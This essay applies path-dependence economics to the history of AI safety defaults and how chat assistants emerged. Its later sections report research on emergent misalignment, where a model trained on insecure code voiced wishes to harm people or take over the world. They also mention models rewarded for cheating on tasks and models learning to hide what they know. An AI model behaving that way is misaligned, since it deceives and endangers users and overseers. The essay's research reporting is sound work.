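# Path dependence in the early technical choices of AI safety

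## What is path dependence, and how would one recognise it in a research field?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they do things their makers never intended. Much of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Between about 2017 and 2023, researchers in the field settled on a few standard ways of working with these models. Economists explain how such standards arise and why they last with a theory called path dependence, which they developed by studying typewriters, railways and video recorders.

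Developers build a language model in two stages. They first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Many repetitions produce a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the continuation may be an answer, but it may equally be four more questions, as on an exam paper.

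The second stage is post-training, which covers all training after text prediction that shapes how the model behaves. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then use preference training, in which raters, who may be people or other AI models, choose between two answers to the same request, and training moves the model towards the kind of answer they chose. The first widely used form was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, then uses that model's scores to guide the training. Developers also reward models for results that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a large international team, found that improvements in AI systems increasingly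 come from post-training, although more computing power in the first stage still helps.

Four habits formed around this process:

- Developers train the model to write the turns of a helpful character in a dialogue, the assistant persona, and safety researchers take this chat assistant as the thing to make safe.
- Comparisons by human raters supply the training signal.
- Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, count as evidence about how capable or how safe a model is.
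- Before release, testers try on purpose to make the system behave badly, so that developers find the faults early. This is red-teaming.

Perhaps anyone who set out to make language models safe would have ended up with these four defaults. Or perhaps they won because of who happened to be working on what in a particular year, and they stay because everybody already uses them. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Lock-in is a state in which such a process can end, where each newcomer adopts the leading option whatever they would otherwise have preferred. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of path dependence inside a single training run, meaning that the finished network depends on the order in which it learned things, and that is a different idea.)

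### The typewriter keyboard

The case that made the theory famous is the order of the letters on a keyboard. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. The machine's typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, struck the paper from underneath, where the typist could not see the result. If a typebar stuck near the printing point, every further stroke printed the same letter again, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to make the typebars clash less often. In 1873 the gun maker Remington took over production. Its mechanics finished the layout and put all the letters a salesman needed to type the words TYPE WRITER in one row.

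QWERTY still did not dominate the market. In 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy, and David estimates that the United States had at most a little over 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors were finding ways to print without typebars, which removed the reason for the layout. Two machines that sold well, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, first came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had enough letters to write over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was moving quickly towards QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 even the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it.

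Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and its teachers built it around the Remington layout from the start. From then on, the typewriter and the typist's memory formed a single system. David named three conditions that together locked that system in. The first is technical interrelatedness: a machine is worth more to an office that can hire people who know its layout. The second is economies of scale across the whole system, or what later writers call increasing returns to adoption, where an option becomes more attractive as more people use it. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave the next office a reason to buy one. The third is that some of the investments are hard to undo, as when a typist who has learned one layout cannot easily learn another.

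The manufacturers, by contrast, could change their keys at little and falling cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists. The party that can change cheaply moves towards the party that cannot, so the second party is the place to look for the source of a lock-in. In the typewriter case, the typists' skill was harder to change than the hardware, although the hardware looks more durable.

David compared the process to an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. In versions where the majority colour has a strong enough advantage, one colour eventually makes up nearly the whole urn. No one can predict which colour it will be, and early draws matter far more than late ones. Expectations can amplify a small lead, because buyers who believe one keyboard layout will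 win have a reason to choose it now.

### Two technologies and a coin toss

The mathematics behind this came largely from W. Brian Arthur, an economist who was then also at Stanford. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur studied what happens when people choose, one after another, between two technologies that both improve with use. He had trouble getting the work into an economics journal, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that had issued it as a working paper. A revised version came out in *The Economic Journal* in 1989. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, by the social scientist Scott Page, puts that version's citations at over 13,000.

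In Arthur's model, people choose between two technologies, A and B. They arrive one at a time, and each must pick one on arrival and keep it. Half are of type R and naturally prefer A, and the other half are of type S and prefer B. An outside observer knows these preferences and how fast each technology improves. The only unknown is the order in which people arrive, which depends on such things as when each person's old machine wore out. Arthur called these things "historical small events" and defined them as whatever the observer does not know.

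The payoff to each person has two parts, a natural liking and a bonus for every earlier adopter. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, sets out the payoffs in general form. With simple numbers they look like this:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | 5 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 3 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |
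| S adopter | 3 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 5 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |

Each choice depends only on the arriving person's type and on A's lead over B in number of adopters. While the lead is small, every R picks A and every S picks B. Since the next person is equally likely to be an R or an S, the lead is equally likely to go up or down by one, which makes it a random walk. An S values A 2 points less than B before adopters are counted, and each adopter in A's lead makes up half a point. At a lead of 4 the two are level, and we suppose the S sticks with B. At a lead of 5 the S chooses A. From then on, both types choose A, so the lead can only grow and B never gets another user. The same happens in reverse when B leads by 5. Mathematicians call such boundaries absorbing barriers, because a walk that reaches one never comes back.

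The order in which people arrive can change the outcome even when the people and their tastes stay the same. If five R types and five S types arrive alternately, the options are tied at five each after ten choices, and either could still win. If the five R types happen to come first, A gains its lead of 5, so the five S types also choose A, and all ten people have chosen it.

In a fair walk between two barriers, the probability of reaching the upper one first equals the distance from the lower barrier divided by the distance between the two. If A's current lead is x, and A wins at barrier nS and B at barrier nR, then A's chance is (x − nR)/(nS − nR). From a level start that gives 5/10, or 50 percent. If A is ahead by 3, it gives (3 + 5)/(5 + 5), or 80 percent. A lead of three early users therefore makes A a strong favourite in a market that may later have millions. From a level start, lock-in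 comes after 25 arrivals on average.

Without the bonus, there are no barriers, and the market shares drift towards half each. The shares also settle at half if the technologies get worse with use, as hydroelectric power does when builders run out of good sites for dams, because newcomers then turn away from whichever option is ahead. The small events have a permanent effect only when returns increase.

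So far neither technology is better than the other. Now suppose that B improves faster and gains 0.6 per adopter, while A still gains 0.5, and that the first six people are all R types. Each of them takes A. The seventh person is an S, who gets 3 + 3 = 6 from A and 5 from B, and so takes A too. Everyone after that does the same, because B has no users and so no bonus. When A has 100 adopters, the next R gets 55 from it and the next S gets 53. If the same hundred people had chosen B, the next R would get 63 and the next S would get 65. B would have been the better choice, even for R types, once more than twenty people were using it. Each person took the best option available at the time, yet nearly everyone who came later ended up with a worse technology. Modest encouragement no longer helps, because an S who arrives after the hundredth adopter would need a subsidy of 48 points to pick B.

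### Harmless, unlucky or avoidable

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a 1995 paper by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, disputes this step from a model in which a worse technology can win to a belief that worse technologies do win. It argues that the result requires that people cannot see ahead and that nobody owns the better technology. If every user's payoff keeps rising as others join, and people can see that B overtakes A after twenty users, they will choose B from the start. If each user's payoff is instead fixed on the day of choosing, as Arthur assumed, people with foresight would rather wait and let others go first. Somebody then has to pay the first users, and an owner of B would be glad to. On the numbers above, the first R needs 2 points to prefer B, the second 1.4, the third 0.8 and the fourth 0.2, and the fifth chooses B without payment. B's owner could earn back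 the total of 4.4 points from a single later customer.

This argument works well for products that somebody sells. It probably carries less weight in research, where nobody owns a published method and a scientist who spends a year proving its worth cannot charge the people who adopt it later. A rich laboratory or a patient funder can take on the owner's role, but only if it wants to.

Liebowitz and Margolis sorted path dependence into three degrees, which they illustrated with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax. If the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, the outcome was lasting but left no one worse off. This is the first degree. If Betamax proved to be better, but only after everybody already had VHS, people might regret the outcome, but they could not have chosen better with what they knew. This is the second degree. In the third degree, the outcome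 is worse, someone knew or knows it is worse, and a feasible, worthwhile change would have prevented it or would still correct it. They thought only these errors, which they called remediable, count against markets, and they knew of no convincing example.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard, which was supposed to be the example of path dependence, was inferior. David had repeated a claim that US Navy experiments during the Second World War showed that the cost of retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, was recovered within ten days. Their popular version of the argument, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how they searched library after library for the Navy report before getting a copy from an organisation in Vermont. The study was poor. Fourteen typists retrained on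 Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while eighteen typists given more training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the experimenters measured the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four, and the Dvorak group's from its very first test to its very last. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment.

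That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists, training four hours a day, needed well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak layout. Strong then gave them more Dvorak training, while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill got the same amount of practice on their own machines. The QWERTY group improved faster. Reason's article also rejects the popular story that a single typing contest in 1888 made QWERTY the standard. Contests were common then, and typists using other keyboards won some of them.

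QWERTY looks like a fairly good example of history deciding an outcome, but a bad example of a serious mistake. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who surveyed the dispute, thinks the critics were right that no one would gain from retraining today's typists, but that they never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. In that account, typing contests mattered little, and QWERTY won because typing schools and manuals taught touch typing for it first. The critics replied that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves. Evidence of whether the makers did so on any scale would settle the matter, but neither side produced it. The loss from keeping QWERTY appears small. The critics cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, and the ergonomist Donald Norman puts it at about 10 percent.

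David replied that the critics had changed the subject. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) defined path dependence as a property of processes that cannot shake free of their past, whether or not they end up somewhere good. David also doubted that the third degree makes sense. If everybody knew that they would gain from a change, even after paying every cost of arranging it, rational people would already have made the change, and the situation would not last long enough for anyone to study. For David and Arthur, lock-in means only that a system will stay where it is until something outside pushes it. The critics' rule that a state too expensive to leave is therefore efficient ignores how the expense arose. The path itself may have produced that expense, which may have been avoidable at the beginning.

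David seems to be right about the definition. One can show that the outcome depended on history without showing that anybody lost by it. As Puffert grants, the critics' standard is still useful for someone who wants to recommend a change. That person needs to explain what the change would be and why it would be worth the trouble.

### Four questions to put to a default

The first test for path dependence in a research field is whether another working option was available when the default was chosen. The Ideal keyboard meets this test because two firms sold machines that had it. An idea that somebody had only sketched would not. For a method in AI, the relevant evidence is when someone first had a working version, what data and computing power it needed, and whether the people who chose the default knew about it. If there was no such rival, the default was adopted because it was the only option,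 not by accident.

Where a rival did exist, the next question is whether small events decided between the two. An outcome is contingent if it could easily have gone another way, given what people knew and had available at the time. Railway gauge is a clear example. More than half of the world's railways run on rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, which Puffert attributes to the engineer George Stephenson having got used to that width on a coal tramway near Newcastle. Stephenson used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the pattern for many others. A rival team for the same contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The example is clear because the documents record who chose the gauge and what the alternative was, and because other regions got other gauges, often depending on which engineer was in charge.

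Evidence against path dependence would be independent groups reaching the same choice, as happened with video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for close to two years before VHS arrived in 1977, with a bigger cassette and longer playing time. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and Liebowitz and Margolis point out that it did the same in Europe and Japan. Luck does not easily explain why an early lead would disappear in every market at once. But the groups have to be independent, and in a small research field they may not be. Even the video markets were not quite separate, because the same Japanese manufacturers supplied them, and Puffert cites research that some manufacturers and dealers backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Agreement between two AI laboratories that read the same papers and hire each other's staff is likewise weaker evidence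 than agreement between two that did not know of each other's work.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes processes in which history affects what happens along the way from those in which it affects where things end up. The California gold strike of the 1840s changed which parts of the American West were settled first, but people would eventually have gone from Ohio to California anyway. Similarly, an anecdote about how a laboratory came to adopt a method in a particular year may show only that the method came early, not that its adoption changed where the field ended up.

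The third question is whether there are increasing returns, meaning that use of the default makes further use more attractive. Popularity alone does not show this, because a method that is simply better will also be popular. Better evidence is a mechanism, such as shared software, a pool of people who already have the skill, or results that others will accept because they can compare them with their own. Stronger still is evidence that newcomers would have preferred another method but adopted the default because everyone around them had. If people keep choosing the default where none of these advantages apply, its merits are the more likely explanation.

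Page shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, so finding them in a field is only limited evidence of it. In the model above, if every adopter had been an R, A would have won in any order of arrival, with or without increasing returns. Constraints can also produce path dependence. During the Second World War the US government stopped firms from raising wages but let them raise benefits, so they competed for workers with health insurance, and American health care came to be organised around employers. In research the obvious constraints are money and people. If a field with a hundred specialists puts eighty of them on one approach, it has twenty left for everything else, and that can determine which approach prevails even if the eightieth specialist does nothing to make the approach more appealing.

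The final question is whether a better option is known and reachable now. This can matter even if the default did not arise by accident. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that people adopted for sound reasons but could not abandon when conditions changed, and he gave the programming language FORTRAN as an example. Showing that an alternative is better requires a comparison like Strong's, which tested retraining on the new keyboard against the same hours of extra practice on the old one. A comparison between a new, well-funded effort and the default as it stands will make the new option look better than it is, as the Navy study did.

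The opposite bias is harder to remove, because the default has had years of improvement that its rival has not. Puffert recounts an argument by the economist Robin Cowan about nuclear power. In Cowan's account, engineers adapted the dominant type of reactor from submarines, and governments hurried it into civilian use for political reasons during the Cold War. The experience that engineers then gained with it made it the sensible choice for each new plant, though other designs might have been better with the same amount of work. Liebowitz and Margolis object that no one can refute such claims, since they depend on what people would have learned from research they never did. The objection is fair, and it means that an early, weak result for a neglected method is little evidence for or against the method's potential. Trials at several levels of effort are more informative, because they show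 whether the gap closes with more work.

Whether a better alternative is "reachable" depends on who would have to change. British railways hauled coal in tiny wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent, according to figures that Puffert takes from the historian Scott, and everyone could see that the small ones were antiquated. But the collieries owned much of the fleet, the law obliged the railways to carry those wagons or pay compensation, and the savings would come only after most of the fleet had changed. The small wagons disappeared after the state had nationalised both the railways and the coal industry. Whether they were a remediable error depends on what it would have cost to change the law earlier, which Scott did not work out. A claim that an AI safety default is remediable needs at least an estimate of the cost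 of switching, and the name of somebody who could arrange it.

It also needs an accurate estimate of the harm the default does now, which is easy to get wrong. People usually patch a bad standard, as David observed, and then count the patches as progress. His example was the work done before the year 2000 to repair old programs that stored dates in a form that would soon fail. Companies counted the spending as productive investment, though some of it went to fixing a choice that programmers had made in a hurry decades before.

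## Why did language models become chat assistants?

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 through what it called a "text in, text out" interface, rather than as a chatbot (OpenAI, 2020). A customer's program sent in text, and GPT-3 returned a continuation that fitted the pattern. Customers got it to do a particular task by putting a few worked examples in the text.

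Conversation was one of many uses of GPT-3. By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on the model and it produced about 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Gwern's *GPT 3* includes examples of book recommendations, interactive stories, films retold in emoji, summaries for schoolchildren, and conversations with historical figures such as Ada Lovelace.

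### One prompt, three models

Early in 2022, OpenAI announced a second kind of model, InstructGPT, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). One example there shows why customers wanted InstructGPT. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. GPT-3 was a base model, so it treated the prompt as the start of a list and continued it.

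When asked to explain the moon landing, InstructGPT replied in one sentence that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, using contractors' work on real customer requests. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT when the researchers added a prefix to GPT-3's prompt to get it to follow instructions. OpenAI gave customers an early version in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default a year later. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that test customers much preferred it, although it did a little worse on some academic benchmarks (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*).

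ChatGPT, the third kind, would also explain the moon landing. If the child then asked "Did they come back?", it would treat the question as part of the conversation about astronauts, while an instruction model would treat it as a new text unless the customer pasted in what came before. ChatGPT also disagreed more readily. The launch post, OpenAI (2022), compares how the two models responded when asked to tell the user about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus came in 2015 and was very excited to be here. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 before imagining the visit.

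The technical step from completing text to holding a conversation is small, because a chat is one long text that the model continues. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind about its model Gopher, explains how to get a chat out of a base model without further training. The text starts with an introduction to a conversation between a user and a highly knowledgeable AI assistant called Gopher, then gives a sample exchange. When a real user types a message, the program adds it to the end with the label "User", and the model writes Gopher's reply. The reply stays in the text, and the next message goes after it. Anyone with access to a good base model could build a crude chat assistant this way, and several groups did.

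### Who tried it

Players of a computer game were probably among the first to prompt a language model to act as a chat assistant. AI Dungeon was a text adventure in which GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, wrote the story in response to whatever the player typed. By February 2020 it had about a million players. From December 2019 the developers let players write their own scenarios. Years later, one player recalled that a popular type opened by announcing a conversation between a human and an advanced AI that was friendly and very helpful, and that they had written one in the summer of 2020. Although this is one player's recollection, the practice is well attested. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* describes how players edited and shared scenarios, and how users of the chat program Project December created characters from an opening paragraph and a few sample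 replies. DeepMind's prompt for Gopher also combined an opening paragraph with sample replies.

Google took a different route to dialogue by training models specifically for conversation, first Meena in 2020 and then LaMDA. *LaMDA* (2022) includes sample conversations with a seal, a film expert and a mountain. A short preset text determined which character the model played, so Google had a capable dialogue system without one fixed assistant character.

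Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, described the assistant in its now familiar form that December. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), whose first author was Amanda Askell, proposed working towards a general-purpose assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless. Its simplest method was a prompt of fourteen fictional conversations, which two of the authors wrote ad hoc. The GitHub user jareddk published the text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. An opening paragraph describes an AI that is, among other things, polite, emotionally aware and "humble-but-knowledgeable". In the conversations, the assistant discusses whether to salt the water for spaghetti, flattens a nested data structure in Python, helps somebody think about a friend's parenting, and confirms to an indignant parent that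 Thomas Jefferson did own slaves. When a user asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends Wikipedia because its memory is "a bit hazy", and gives its best guess only when pressed.

The same file contains instructions for the people who would rate the assistant. Raters were to treat it like a friend or an expert, bring it any task that could be done in text, and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. By April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had used such choices to train an assistant. It described the assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) but did not release it to the public. DeepMind presented its own dialogue agent, Sparrow, in September 2022.

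### A side branch at OpenAI

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave a first-hand account in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. After GPT-3, several people at OpenAI were trying to make base models easier to prompt, and this grew into the work on instruction-following models. Schulman came to work on chat through WebGPT, a project that used web browsing to answer questions. People usually have follow-up questions, and the model should sometimes ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, so after the first version of WebGPT it was clear to the team that the next should be conversational.

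The team built the chat assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022, and worked on it for most of the year. The assistant turned out to be good at helping with code. It also knew enough without looking things up that browsing, the project's original purpose, stopped being the interesting part. Friends and family tried it, and the team considered a public release.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Instruction following was OpenAI's flagship effort because its customers used those models, so the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 relied on that effort's data and methods. They sometimes gave amazing answers and sometimes made things up or wrote "pretty unhinged" text. Everyone got excited about them, and "people forgot about chat for a little while", as Schulman put it. The chat team kept working and eventually combined the instruction-following and chat training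 data. The chat models were easier to use and handled their own limitations more sensibly.

Schulman's explanation is that raters found chat easier to judge. An instruction model's task was roughly to "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way", which is hard to judge. Suppose the text is half of an angry letter to a landlord. The model could finish it in the same tone, soften it, or advise the writer not to send it, and careful raters could reasonably disagree about which is best. The model would then be trained on contradictory judgments. With chat, Schulman said, people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like, so they could tell what the model was supposed to do, and the model ended up with a more coherent personality.

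This account comes from Schulman, who led the winning project and was speaking after it had succeeded, and OpenAI's launch post contains no figures on how well raters agreed in the two formats. It is still believable, because Schulman freely admits that the company's main effort was elsewhere, and the launch post describes the same mixture of data as he does. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue and added it.

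OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview to collect feedback from users. Many employees did not notice the release, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. Some who noticed placed bets on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. OpenAI was also still developing instruction models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered ChatGPT together with a new instruction model that could handle more complex instructions and write longer texts.

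### Would the field have reached chat anyway?

Chat became the default even though other working options existed. Completion and instruction models were already on sale, customers had built hundreds of products on them, and in the autumn of 2022 OpenAI was putting more effort into instruction models than into chat.

The main evidence that the chat assistant was not an accident is that so many groups arrived at dialogue. How strong this evidence is depends on how independent the groups were, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not very independent. Askell was the first author of Anthropic's paper on the assistant and a co-author of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which takes the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" from her work at Anthropic. DeepMind published its prompt for Gopher in the same month that Anthropic published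 its own prompt, so neither group can have copied the other's publication, though they could have learned of each other's work in other ways.

Better evidence comes from more distant groups, which had different aims but still ended up with a model that takes turns with a user. Google had its chatbot Meena before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Most AI Dungeon players were not researchers and wanted entertainment. The WebGPT project moved to dialogue because of how people ordinarily ask questions.

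The groups did share a culture. Chatbots are decades older than large language models, and raters presumably got their idea of a helpful robot from science fiction, which is full of polite talking computers. This makes the groups less independent of one another, but it does not make the outcome more accidental, because the same films and messaging apps would push people towards chat again if the years from 2019 were rerun. It therefore seems that the field would have reached the chat format by several routes.

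Chat assistants could have arrived at a different time. Anthropic could have released one in the spring of 2022. OpenAI might have released a version of GPT-4 that followed instructions if the early ones had been less erratic. An outside developer might also have been first. Schulman thought that someone who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 would have got fairly close to ChatGPT after several rounds of training, perhaps without reinforcement learning. He thought a chat wrapper around OpenAI's latest instruction model would also have come close. One possible reason no customer did this earlier is that OpenAI reviewed every application before launch. In 2020, it considered applications especially easy to misuse if they let people generate a lot of text from any prompt, as a general chatbot does.

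If the ingredients for chat assistants were widely available, a different decision at OpenAI would probably have delayed them by months, or at most a year or two. Page gives the similar example of a gold strike, which changed when people went west but not whether they went.

### The character in the chat

A chat needs a character for the user to talk to, and the groups chose different ones. LaMDA could play a seal, and Project December let users invent any character they liked. Even the laboratories that chose an AI assistant gave it different personalities. Anthropic's was humble, while Gopher's lines in DeepMind's sample dialogue include "I'm a genius!" and an explanation that it runs in a big data centre. OpenAI's came from conversations in which trainers improvised the assistant's half. All three assistants were knowledgeable and polite and tried to answer the question. Any group that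 wanted a useful product would probably have chosen those traits, but the rest of the personality depended on who was writing.

Companies had practical reasons to build one assistant instead of many characters, but it was not the only option. Schulman saw the Google chatbots as mostly for fun, since they could take on a persona but could not help reorganise a program's code. One dependable character is enough for that kind of work, and a company can give its raters a single description to judge against. Safety researchers also have just one set of behaviour to specify and test. These are reasons to offer a good general assistant, but they do not rule out a range of characters with separate standards, which Google's system shows was technically possible.

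In the essay *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) traces the assistant character to Anthropic's 2021 paper and argues that safety researchers invented the character to study it. They wanted to work on aligning a general AI helper before anyone had built one, so they had a language model play the part.

The argument begins with how a base model predicts text. To continue a page well, the model has to infer who is writing, such as a lawyer or an angry teenager, and its predictions depend on what it infers. It has seen many examples of most kinds of author, but in 2021 it had seen none of a capable AI assistant talking to the public, because no such assistant existed. The prompt supplied a few adjectives and some sample conversations, which show what the assistant does for users but very little of what it is. This gap is the "void" in the title. For example, the hazy memory in the Bangladesh example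 would imply a past if the assistant were a person, but nothing in the prompt indicates what the assistant has instead.

On this view, later training only lightly constrains the assistant character, and the model fills in the rest from text about such characters in its earlier training data. For early assistants, that text was largely fiction. The data for later models also includes ChatGPT transcripts, news stories about chatbots that misbehaved, and researchers' warnings that AI systems will deceive people. Nostalgebraist worries that these warnings help shape the character. Anthropic has since named the essay as one of the precursors of its own account of how assistants get their traits.

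The essay is only partly right as history. Game players had prompted for a helpful AI before Anthropic existed, though the 2021 paper may well be the first publication to propose the character. Nostalgebraist told readers that some factual details came from memory. The paper is also not the only source of ChatGPT. OpenAI adopted the paper's standard of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness for InstructGPT, but in his account of the move to dialogue, Schulman mentions WebGPT and Google's chatbots, not Anthropic. The essay is right that safety researchers did much of the work at both companies. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

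Most replies to nostalgebraist debate whether the assistant character's sparse original definition still matters, rather than the history itself. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with nearly all of the essay but thought it greatly underrates post-training. He argued that if a model could become only a good character or a bad one, text about misaligned AI might slightly change the odds, but post-training has an effect many orders of magnitude stronger and so decides which one appears. Sam Marks, another researcher, added that a hopeful story about AI would not help much if developers then rewarded the model for cheating on its tasks. Chris Leong observed that there is less of a void now because companies write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Richard Ngo thought the gap was not unique to AI, since a child who wants to be polite also starts with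 little idea of what politeness involves and works it out over time.

If Hubinger is right, the character improvised in 2021 is of only historical interest, because any developer can train a model to have a different one. The pseudonymous writer janus thought training erases earlier influences less completely, and that earlier chatbots strongly affect later ones, whose training text includes their conversations. The example was Sydney, the erratic personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. If later models tend to imitate Sydney and developers respond by penalising every mention of the name, the models may keep the tendency but learn to hide what they know about Sydney, and the habit of hiding things may spread to other subjects. Janus suggested that a developer would do better to train a model to acknowledge the influence and to distinguish itself from Sydney.

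These positions are partly compatible, because strong training can determine the behaviour that developers check while older influences survive in behaviour they don't check. If so, the order of events mattered more for the assistant's character than for the chat format, because the first famous assistant supplied much of the text from which later models learned what an assistant is. One reader who discussed the essay proposed testing this by training a series of base models on text that ends in different years, giving each the same post-training, and comparing the resulting assistants. However, there is much less text from the earlier years, so the models with the earliest cutoffs would also be the weakest.

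## Does the assistant format persist in newer models and agents?

Chat products still use DeepMind's method with Gopher, in which a program lays out a conversation as one long text and the model continues it. The labels are now more formal. Software called a dialogue template puts markers around each message to identify it as the user's or the assistant's, and usually places the developer's standing instructions, the system prompt, at the top. The text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes one token after another until it produces the marker that closes the turn, and the program shows the user the text between those two markers.

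Agents run inside the same template. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If a user asks it to fix a bug, the model may start its turn by writing a request, in a fixed format, to open a certain file. The surrounding program opens the file and adds its contents to the text as a new turn, labelled as tool output. The program then opens another assistant turn, in which the model may write a request to change a line or run a test. This can go on for hundreds of turns before the user gets an answer, so most of the conversation is between the model and this program.

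Without the template, a modern model can still behave much as GPT-3 did. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no markers around them. The model produced the rest of a Jupyter notebook file instead of a poem, as though the sentence were a line in that file.

### A character the model already knows

The persona selection model starts from the same idea as nostalgebraist's essay, that a language model learns to simulate many kinds of character as it learns to predict text. On this theory, post-training then refines one of these characters, the assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. Training on a particular answer should therefore make the assistant more like someone who would give that answer.

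This would explain the strange results that researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the requests had nothing to do with either. A programmer who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training data is evidence that the assistant is malicious too. In a more innocent case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

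The best support for the persona theory comes from a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but reworded the requests to ask for insecure code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. If the code itself caused the misalignment, the new wording should have made little difference. The persona theory predicts the large effect, because an obliging programmer would write insecure code on request.

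Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and the assistant is only a mask. At the other, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character. They give two reasons to think the character explains most of the behaviour. Nearly all post-training consists of dialogues in which the assistant does things a helpful person might do, and training tends to reuse abilities a network already has. However, networks that learned chess and Go with no human games to copy became superhuman players without simulating anyone. There is more room for something similar in language models as developers put more computing power into post-training. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but this was an impression they didn't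 support with measurements.

In one experiment, the assistant character's preferences affected what Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote as the user. The model had to complete a user's message that promised a probability exercise if a coin landed heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The text stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, while its base model gave the two about equal odds.

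If the theory is roughly right, developers have a technical reason to keep the assistant format, because the base model already contains a character suited to being a capable agent and dialogue is an easy way to elicit it. That reason would be weaker for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

### The assistant axis

If post-training picks out a character that already exists, the network should contain traces of that character before post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces using three models with publicly available parameters: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

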